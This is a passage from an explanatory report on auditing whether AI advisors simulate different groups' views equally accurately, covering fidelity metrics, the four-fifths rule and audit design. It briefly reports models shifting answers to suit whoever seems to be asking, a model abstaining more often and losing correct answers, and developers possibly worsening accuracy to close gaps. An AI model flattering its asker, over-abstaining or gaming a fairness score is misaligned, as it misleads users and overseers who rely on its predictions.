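One proposed remedy is to train a model on a country's survey answers. Da Silva and colleagues tested CultureLLM, a method that paraphrases 50 survey questions many times and trains the model to give one target answer per question for the whole country. They made a German and a Mexican version of six open models, then tested them on the four questions, which were not in the training data.

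On average, the combined score fell by 0.024 with German training and by 0.014 with Mexican training. German training raised the score in 21 of 48 comparisons and lowered it in 23.

Within Mexico, Mexican training moved the models' average answers 0.038 closer to the real average, but the combined score fell by 0.010. A developer who checked only the national average would have considered the training a success. The combined score probably fell because training on a single target answer teaches a model what a typical Mexican says but not how Mexicans differ. Median adaptability within Mexico fell from 0.616 to 0.421, and German training had a similar effect within Germany.

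Da Silva and colleagues tried two other methods on one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Training on countries' full response distributions raised its median combined score from 0.259 to 0.330, though the training data included two of the four test questions. Training on the distributions of American subgroups lowered the score to 0.167. This may only mean that data on American subgroups don't help much in predicting how groups in Germany or Russia respond.

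Extra training on survey data had more encouraging results in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026). The study changed details such as age or education in profiles from the European Social Survey and compared the shift in a model's answers with the real difference between such people. The training reduced the average error from 0.262 to 0.164 points on the response scale, on questions the model had not been trained on. The German and Mexican results therefore cast doubt on one training method but are weaker evidence against survey training in general.

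### The Fidelity Parity Ratio and the four-fifths rule

Population Fidelity describes a whole set of groups. Khan and colleagues introduced the Fidelity Parity Ratio at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 to test more directly whether a model is about as accurate for one group as for another. They compare the ratio with a threshold of four-fifths.

For 50 groups defined by several identities at once, one study measured the Wasserstein distance between the views of 193 human raters and those of five open models. The ratio was below four-fifths for disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status in all five.

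The study was about stereotypes, so its ground truth is what the raters thought of each group. A low ratio for disability means the models reproduced people's views of some groups less faithfully than their views of others. It doesn't show that the models would simulate disabled people's own opinions badly.

Ratios of this kind also depend on whether one divides fidelities or errors. Suppose a model's distance is 0.10 for townspeople and 0.25 for farmers. If fidelity is one minus the distance, the ratio of fidelities is 0.75 ÷ 0.90, or 0.83, and the model passes. The ratio of errors is 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 0.40, and the model fails badly.

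The threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment law. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) explains that under this rule, a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. If an employer hires half of its male applicants, it should hire at least 40% of its female applicants.

In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object to AI researchers turning this rule into a general measure of fairness. They argue that the rule is only one part of discrimination law, and that software toolkits have copied the number without the legal context. An employer whose test fails the rule can still defend the test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but a ratio of fidelities has no second stage in which a disparity can be justified.

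The 80% threshold also loses its meaning when it is applied to simulation errors. In hiring, the ratio compares two groups' chances of getting a job, but a ratio of two errors doesn't show how accurate the model is for either group. A model with errors of 0.01 and 0.02 would fail with a ratio of 0.5, although it is excellent for both groups, while one with errors of 0.40 and 0.45 would pass with a ratio of 0.89, although it is useless for both.

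The rule is losing official support even in employment. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines behind it conflict with federal law on job discrimination, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also plans to rescind parts of the guidelines. National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected final action for November 2026.

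A fixed threshold is a poor pass mark, but it can still be useful for flagging results that need a closer look, if auditors choose the formula in advance and publish the distances alongside the ratio.

### Whether the errors fall on the same groups

Boelaert and colleagues argue that a group a model simulates badly on one topic will not necessarily be simulated badly on the next. They tested models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Each model gave strongly biased answers with little variation on a given topic, but the bias varied randomly from one topic to another. They call this pattern "machine bias".

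Mixtral 8x7B's answers about happiness varied less between groups than the real survey answers did. The median distance between two groups was 0.033 in the simulation and 0.115 in the survey. When a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, the groups that score well for accuracy are those whose real answers happen to be close to it.

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of any group are happy and 30% trust other people. The real figures are 65% and 50% for retired people, and 45% and 35% for students. On happiness, the model is off by 5 points for retired people and 15 for students. On trust, it is off by 20 points for retired people and 5 for students. The average error is 12.5 points for retired people and 10 for students. An audit that compared only these averages would find a gap of 2.5 points and miss the gaps of 10 points on happiness and 15 on trust, which partly cancel out because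 they are in opposite directions.

Boelaert and colleagues seriously challenge the usual explanation of unequal fidelity. *Synthetic social data* (2025) contrasts their account with the "social bias hypothesis" that models mainly reflect the views of dominant social groups. If Boelaert and colleagues are right, the town official can't assume that the advice favours the town, because the model could understand the townspeople better on compensation and the farmers better on guarantees.

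In their results, a group's distance from the model's average answer explained up to 95% of the variation in error. This is less informative than it looks, because if a model gives everyone the same answer, a group's error is by definition its distance from that answer. The figure confirms that the simulated groups hardly vary, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer is consistently close to the same groups' answers, which is the point in dispute. Four questions and five countries are limited evidence for settling that.

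The "random" errors here also don't necessarily change each time someone asks the question. Repeating the question didn't help in the election study by Qi and colleagues, and it won't remove either an arbitrary or a systematic bias.

Several later results support the idea that errors depend on the model and topic:

- Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that simulated preferences for flights, restaurants and products depended more on the choice of model than on the wording of the prompt. Even different sizes of Llama disagreed strongly.
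- *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) ran 21 tests of whether a model's error depended on the rater's demographic group, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. In one dataset, though, the error rate was 0.38 for Black raters and 0.23 to 0.30 for other ethnic groups, so a real gap may have gone undetected.
- *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* points out that Americans over 65 were among the worst-represented groups in one earlier study and Generation Z in another. Those studies measured different things, however, which could explain the difference without any randomness in the models.

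Evidence also suggests that models consistently simulate some groups less accurately. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites several studies suggesting lower accuracy for historically disadvantaged groups, older people and others who are poorly represented on the internet. *SocioBench* (2025) found highly significant differences between continents for every model it evaluated, though this doesn't by itself show that the same continents came last each time.

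The election study by Qi and colleagues contains both patterns. The exaggeration by gender and education was consistent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors by race varied between elections. It had a large error for Native Americans in 2020 but did not significantly misrepresent any racial group in 2016.

The evidence for a consistent disadvantage is stronger between countries than between groups within a country. Nine models in the 59-country comparison did better for Western countries, and the frontier models of 2026 were still equivalent to more survey respondents in Europe than in Africa or Latin America. Even in the five countries that Boelaert and colleagues chose, da Silva and colleagues found an average accuracy of 0.77 to 0.78 for the United States, Germany and Australia and about 0.75 for Mexico and Russia. The difference is small but in the direction the social bias hypothesis predicts.

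### Evidence that would separate the two views

A decisive test would ask several models about the same groups on many unrelated topics. For each model, researchers could then split the errors into parts:

error = average + group + topic + (group × topic) + chance

The group part of the inequality is the disadvantage a group has across all topics. The group × topic part is how much the group's position varies by topic. The social bias hypothesis predicts a large group part that is similar across models, while the machine bias hypothesis predicts that most of the inequality will be in the group × topic part. A simpler test would identify the worst-simulated groups on half of the topics, then check whether they are still the worst on the other half and with another developer's model.

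Small surveys would bias this test towards finding machine bias, because chance errors also make a group's position fluctuate. Researchers could estimate this effect by splitting the human respondents in two and comparing the halves.

They would also have to account for identity mattering more on some questions than on others. *Necessary for What?* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the variation in real people's answers a profile explains on each question, then checking whether the models' errors correlate with it. If they do, a group might look badly simulated only because the survey asked about subjects where it differs most from everyone else.

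The same paper warns that an audit can only cover differences that the survey supports, which leaves out many small groups and combinations of identities. Models may know least about these people. A test could therefore find mostly arbitrary errors among large groups and miss a consistent disadvantage for small ones.

Until such a test exists, auditors should report gaps topic by topic. If they average answers across topics first, any measure in the table below can miss a gap that favors one group on some topics and another group on others.

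| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance for each group | Size of the error in a group's answers | Whether the model beats a blind guess |
| Score relative to a uniform guess | Whether the model knows anything useful about the group | How large the error is in practice |
| Change when the prompt names the group | Whether the identity prompt helps or harms | How accurate the final answer is |
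| Country equality index | Uneven accuracy across many countries | Which countries lose, and equally poor accuracy everywhere |
| Share of variation explained | Identity that predicts answers too well | Whether groups are too far apart or their members too alike |
| Adaptability | Compression and exaggeration | Whether the right groups differ |
| Structure | Differences between the wrong groups | Which side each group is on, and any dispute with only two groups |
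| Fidelity Parity Ratio | Large relative gaps between groups | Equally poor accuracy for everyone |

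## How to audit an AI advisor

The town in the water dispute has to decide whether to trust its AI model's advice about the farmers. Before an index can summarise the model's errors, an auditor has to choose which groups to ask about, what counts as a correct answer and how many questions to ask. Researchers already do much of this for simulated surveys, but hardly anyone has done it for advice.

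### Parties, ground truth and questions

The audit starts with a list of the parties the model will have to describe, including its own users. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing the groups before anyone sees a result. They give the example of an electricity supplier that wants to know whether a new tariff would change when people charge their electric cars. They expect access to a private charging point to matter more in this case than simple demographics. In the water dispute, the auditor might separate farmers who have their own wells from those who depend on the river.

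The auditor then needs real data on each group to check the model against. Surveys suit large groups, but Kutzner and colleagues point out that surveys record what people say they would do. A farmer who tells a pollster that the offer is fair may still refuse to sign. Models trained to be helpful also have difficulty imitating people who don't know about an option or can't manage the process, so they may overestimate how many of those people take up the option.

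An auditor can test a model's predictions about organisations against their recorded decisions. *Simulating Organized Group Behavior* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,052 decisions by 44 organisations and had models predict what each organisation did next. On the part of the data taken from Wikipedia, the small model Qwen2.5 7B averaged 61.5 out of 100, where a prediction that neither matches nor contradicts the real decision earns 50. Its scores ranged from 52.1 for energy organisations to 69.4 for educational ones.

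Members of a group can also judge the answers. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that as many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, with equal approval on both sides. Asking farmers this question would show whether they recognise themselves in the model's description, but not whether 20% or 60% of them would accept the offer.

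The questions should be newer than the model's training data, or the test may measure what the model has memorized. The newest decisions in Zou and colleagues' collection date from March 2026, so they will stop being useful as developers train models on later text. Providers update models without notice, so the auditor should record the version and repeat the test after an update.

The test should use the languages that users write in. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models played both sides of a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. They accepted 92% of offers in English and 69% in Punjabi. An English-only test could therefore miss a large change in the models' behaviour, though these results are not evidence about Punjabi speakers.

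Finally, the auditor reports each group's result separately, with the worst result next to the average. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a simulation's agreement with real survey results was 0.85 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.40 for conservatives. The conservative sample was small, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Each result also needs a baseline that involves no AI. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that studies of individual predictions usually leave this baseline out.

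### How many questions each group needs

Suppose the model is right on 80% of questions about the town and 65% of questions about the farmers. The number of questions needed to detect this difference is, for each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of finding a gap when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The result is 7.85 × 0.3875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 135.2, so the auditor needs 136 questions per group.

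| Accuracy for the two groups | Questions per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 |
| 80% and 65% | 136 |
| 80% and 70% | 291 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,091 |

A test with 20 questions per group, the number Amina answered, could reliably detect only an enormous gap.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so asking the model the same question again doesn't count as another. If the auditor asks five questions on each topic and results within a topic have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2, from 136 to 245. Comparing every pair of five groups takes ten comparisons, and a threshold strict enough for all ten raises the original 136 to 230.

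Small human samples can make a model look less accurate for one group than another when it isn't. Suppose an answer counts as correct if it is within ten percentage points of the survey result. If half of a group supports a proposal and the survey reached only 30 members, a model that gives the true figure of 50% would be marked correct only about 80% of the time, because the survey result is often more than ten points off. With 300 members, it would almost always be marked correct. The auditor should compare groups with similar sample sizes, or randomly drop respondents from the larger sample.

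### Swapping the client or the countries

An auditor can find some errors without knowing the right answer. The auditor has the model estimate how many farmers would accept the offer, once as the town's advisor and once as the farmers' advisor. If the estimates are 60% for the town and 30% for the farmers, at least one must be wrong. Such a shift is plausible because models also change their answers to political questions to suit whoever seems to be asking. Matching estimates are only weak evidence of accuracy, since both could be wrong.

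*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test with countries. The researchers wrote invented conflicts in which one country attacks another, then swapped the countries' names and changed nothing else. Seven open models classified each act under international law, rated its severity, and argued for the attacker and for the target. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored, from 0 to 15, how differently each model treated the two versions.

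For countries in conflict or political tension, the averages ranged from 2.87 for GPT-OSS-120B to 4.96 for Qwen3.5-122B. Every model treated these countries less evenly than it treated fictional countries and real ones without a recent conflict, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. Rewording a prompt's opening sentence also changed the answers substantially, so an auditor who swapped the parties without using comparison countries could mistake ordinary inconsistency for bias.

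*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) adds another safeguard by asking a model which country acted more justifiably and then which acted less justifiably. A model that really favours one country should change its answer. If the model names the same country both times, it is probably reacting to the wording or the order.

These tests measure equal treatment when only the names differ. The town and the farmers also have different interests and options, so good advice to one should differ from good advice to the other. To control for this, an auditor could invent two sets of point values, like those in the shrine dispute, and swap them between the "town" and the "farmers". The auditor would then count how many points each client gains by following the advice. If a client with the same values did worse whenever it was labeled "farmers", the label would be the cause. This version still seems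 to be only a proposal.

It would also test whether the model gives good advice, which a fidelity score can't measure. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents bargained over a car with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. When only the seller saw a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had such a list. The seller often identified the priorities correctly and then simply accommodated them. A model can therefore understand the farmers well and still give the town poor advice.

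### Comparing predicted and actual acceptance

The most direct way to test advice is to predict whether someone will accept an offer, then make the offer and record the response. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 113 works on systems that model other people or agents. Only nine measured, in their main evaluations, how a real person responded to an action that a system or experimenter had chosen, and only two of those properly scored a forecast of the response. None of the 25 works on language models did so in any experiment.

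Jiang and Wang propose an experiment for a negotiation assistant:

1. Choose one point in the negotiation and write two possible messages, such as a concession and a repeat of the offer with a justification.
2. Record the model's predicted chance of acceptance for each message.
3. Pick one message at random, send it, and record whether the person accepts.
4. Compare the prediction with the response.

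The random choice matters because people may concede when they already expect a deal. A model trained on recorded negotiations could learn that concessions often come before agreement without learning whether they persuade anyone.

For each response, the error is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted chance of acceptance and y is 1 if the person accepts and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts a 60% chance that a farmer will accept and the farmer refuses, the score is 0.36. Jiang and Wang would require the model to beat two simpler predictors, one that uses the conversation but not the message, and one that uses only how often people accept each message.

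These baselines matter even more when the auditor compares groups. If 20% of farmers accept, a perfect forecast of 20% still scores 0.16 on average. For townspeople who split evenly, the best possible average is 0.25. The raw scores would make the model look better for the farmers, although it forecast both groups perfectly.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested similar predictions in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They had 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predict 10,050 decisions that people made while playing bargaining and other games against language models. The base models predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But the post-trained models predicted better in the first round of a game, before the players had any history, so an audit should include later rounds too.

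Their main measure was correlation, which can't show whether a model overestimates acceptance. They also set out to compare different types of models, whereas an audit would compare groups of people.

An auditor could add forecasts to an experiment such as Yang and Nyarko's, where a revised deal takes effect only if both parties accept it. The mediator would predict each party's answer before showing anyone the proposal. If the pairs were drawn from both sides of a real divide, comparing the predictions with the actual answers would show which side the mediator predicts better.

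### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Unequal accuracy does less harm if the model's stated confidence is lower for the groups it predicts less accurately. Suppose it is right about the town 80% of the time and about the farmers 65% of the time, but its average stated confidence is 82% for both. It is overconfident by 2 percentage points about the town and 17 about the farmers, and the official has no warning that the predictions about the farmers are worse. An auditor can calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy for each group from the questions already in the audit.

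Related evidence suggests that many models would fail this test. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models 1,064 questions about local culture, drawn from native sources and covering 11 language groups. They report that the models remained highly certain about unfamiliar cultures. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that calibration was consistently best in English. It also found that the models' internal probabilities were a better guide to accuracy than the confidence they expressed in words, which is all that users see.

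Both studies concern a model's confidence in its own answers. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for predictions about the two sides of a dispute.

| Test | Already run | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers by group | Many survey studies | Testing every party a deployed advisor describes |
| Swapping the parties | Abboud and colleagues, with countries | Counting what each client gains from the advice |
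| Predicted and actual acceptance | Shapira and colleagues, in games | Comparing groups, with offers assigned at random |
| Confidence and accuracy | Chen and colleagues, on cultural facts | Comparing the two sides of a dispute |

### What developers and evaluators publish

Large developers mostly publish tests of political even-handedness. In Anthropic's 2025 paired-request test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96% and GPT-5 89%. The test covers 150 topics, mainly from American politics, and evaluates one reply at a time. It also measures how often a model refuses and how often it mentions opposing views.

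Later scores are higher. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave three of its 5.5 models a 99% even-handedness score in October 2026. The site couldn't find how many prompt pairs Anthropic used or which grader scored them.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, covering each of 100 topics from five political angles. An automated grader checks the answers for five problems, such as covering only one side or dismissing the user's view. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI began with American English and says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere.

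Outside evaluators also measure the political leanings of AI models. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated from it on migration, crime and gender.

None of these tests compares a model's predictions about Republicans or Swedish voters with what those people think, so the town official can't tell from a score of 99% whether the model predicts farmers' views accurately.

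American rules on AI bias also focus on a model's own slant. A July 2025 executive order aims to keep "woke" AI out of government. That October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it wasn't clear how companies could comply. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publicity about neutrality to the Trump administration's campaign on the issue. A company could meet a demand for neutral answers without testing how well its model simulates a particular group. It is unclear whether any law or technical standard elsewhere requires such a test.

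Kutzner and colleagues offer a voluntary 12-item checklist. Its items include results by group, the size of each human sample, the model's version, who ran the validation and whether they have ties to the developer. The question of ties also applies to the checklist, because four of its seven authors are founders or employees of a company that sells simulated audiences, and the company paid for the other three authors' time.

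### Objections to equal accuracy as a goal

Closed states and armed groups rarely allow surveys, but auditors can use public votes, past agreements and broken promises. They can also run the client swap, which requires no ground truth. When nothing else is available, auditors should label the group "untested". Kutzner and colleagues would keep such a group in the results and mark it as missing, because good accuracy for other groups is not evidence of good accuracy for that one.

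Groups also dispute who speaks for them. A farmers' union may reject an offer that most farmers would accept, so a survey of farmers and an interview with the union's leader would give different ground truths. The auditor should test the model's predictions of whoever will make the decision, which is the union if it signs the agreement or the farmers if each signs separately. Where both matter, the audit should test them as separate parties.

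A more serious objection is that accurate simulation helps manipulators. A model that understands the farmers could help the town find the lowest payment they would accept, or the fear most likely to make them sign. Equal accuracy would give the farmers the same advantage over the town, but only if they could use the same model equally well. The car sellers failed to exploit what they knew, but this isn't very reassuring, because a human negotiator with that information might exploit it more effectively.

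Poor accuracy is a bad defence against manipulation because it also leads to offers that nobody wants and makes honest mediators guess. Limiting who can see detailed predictions addresses manipulation more directly. Yang and Nyarko suggest a neutral mediator with a duty not to use or reveal what either side confides in ways that harm that side. They note the objection that a company can't be fully loyal to both its users and its shareholders, but think it is weaker when the mediator serves two people in one deal and doesn't make money from their information.

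Developers could also equalize accuracy by making the model worse. If its accuracy is 80% for the town and 65% for the farmers, lowering the town's figure to 65% would close the gap without helping either group. It could hurt the farmers too, because in the shrine dispute a mediator's mistake about one group made the other group lose points. Auditors can discourage this by setting a minimum accuracy for every group and judging improvement by the accuracy for the worst-simulated group.

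### What to do when a group does badly

The easiest response to unequal accuracy is to disclose it. The official should see "65% correct on questions about farmers, 80% about townspeople" beside the prediction, because a general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't show which group the predictions are less accurate for. But the figures don't correct the prediction, and a busy official may ignore them.

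The model could abstain instead, but Chen and colleagues' results for two versions of Claude suggest that this reduces correct answers as well as wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no definite answer to 17.8% of the cultural questions, while Opus 4.7 gave none to 38.8%. Wrong answers fell from 34.1% to 21.7%, and correct ones fell from 48.1% to 39.5%. The versions may differ in other ways too. Abstaining also creates a problem in disputes, because if the model abstains only on questions about the farmers, the official will hear mostly about the town.

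Consulting a group's members takes more time but can supply the missing information. The town could ask a random sample of farmers about the offer, then give their answers to the model or rely on the survey alone. Such a survey is rarely possible with an armed group.

Restricting how the model is used makes sense when consultation isn't possible or hasn't happened yet. Kutzner and colleagues require less evidence for using a simulation to generate ideas than for using it to predict behaviour or allocate resources. By that standard, the official could use a model that is right about farmers 65% of the time to draft questions for a meeting with them, but should not use it to set the payment.
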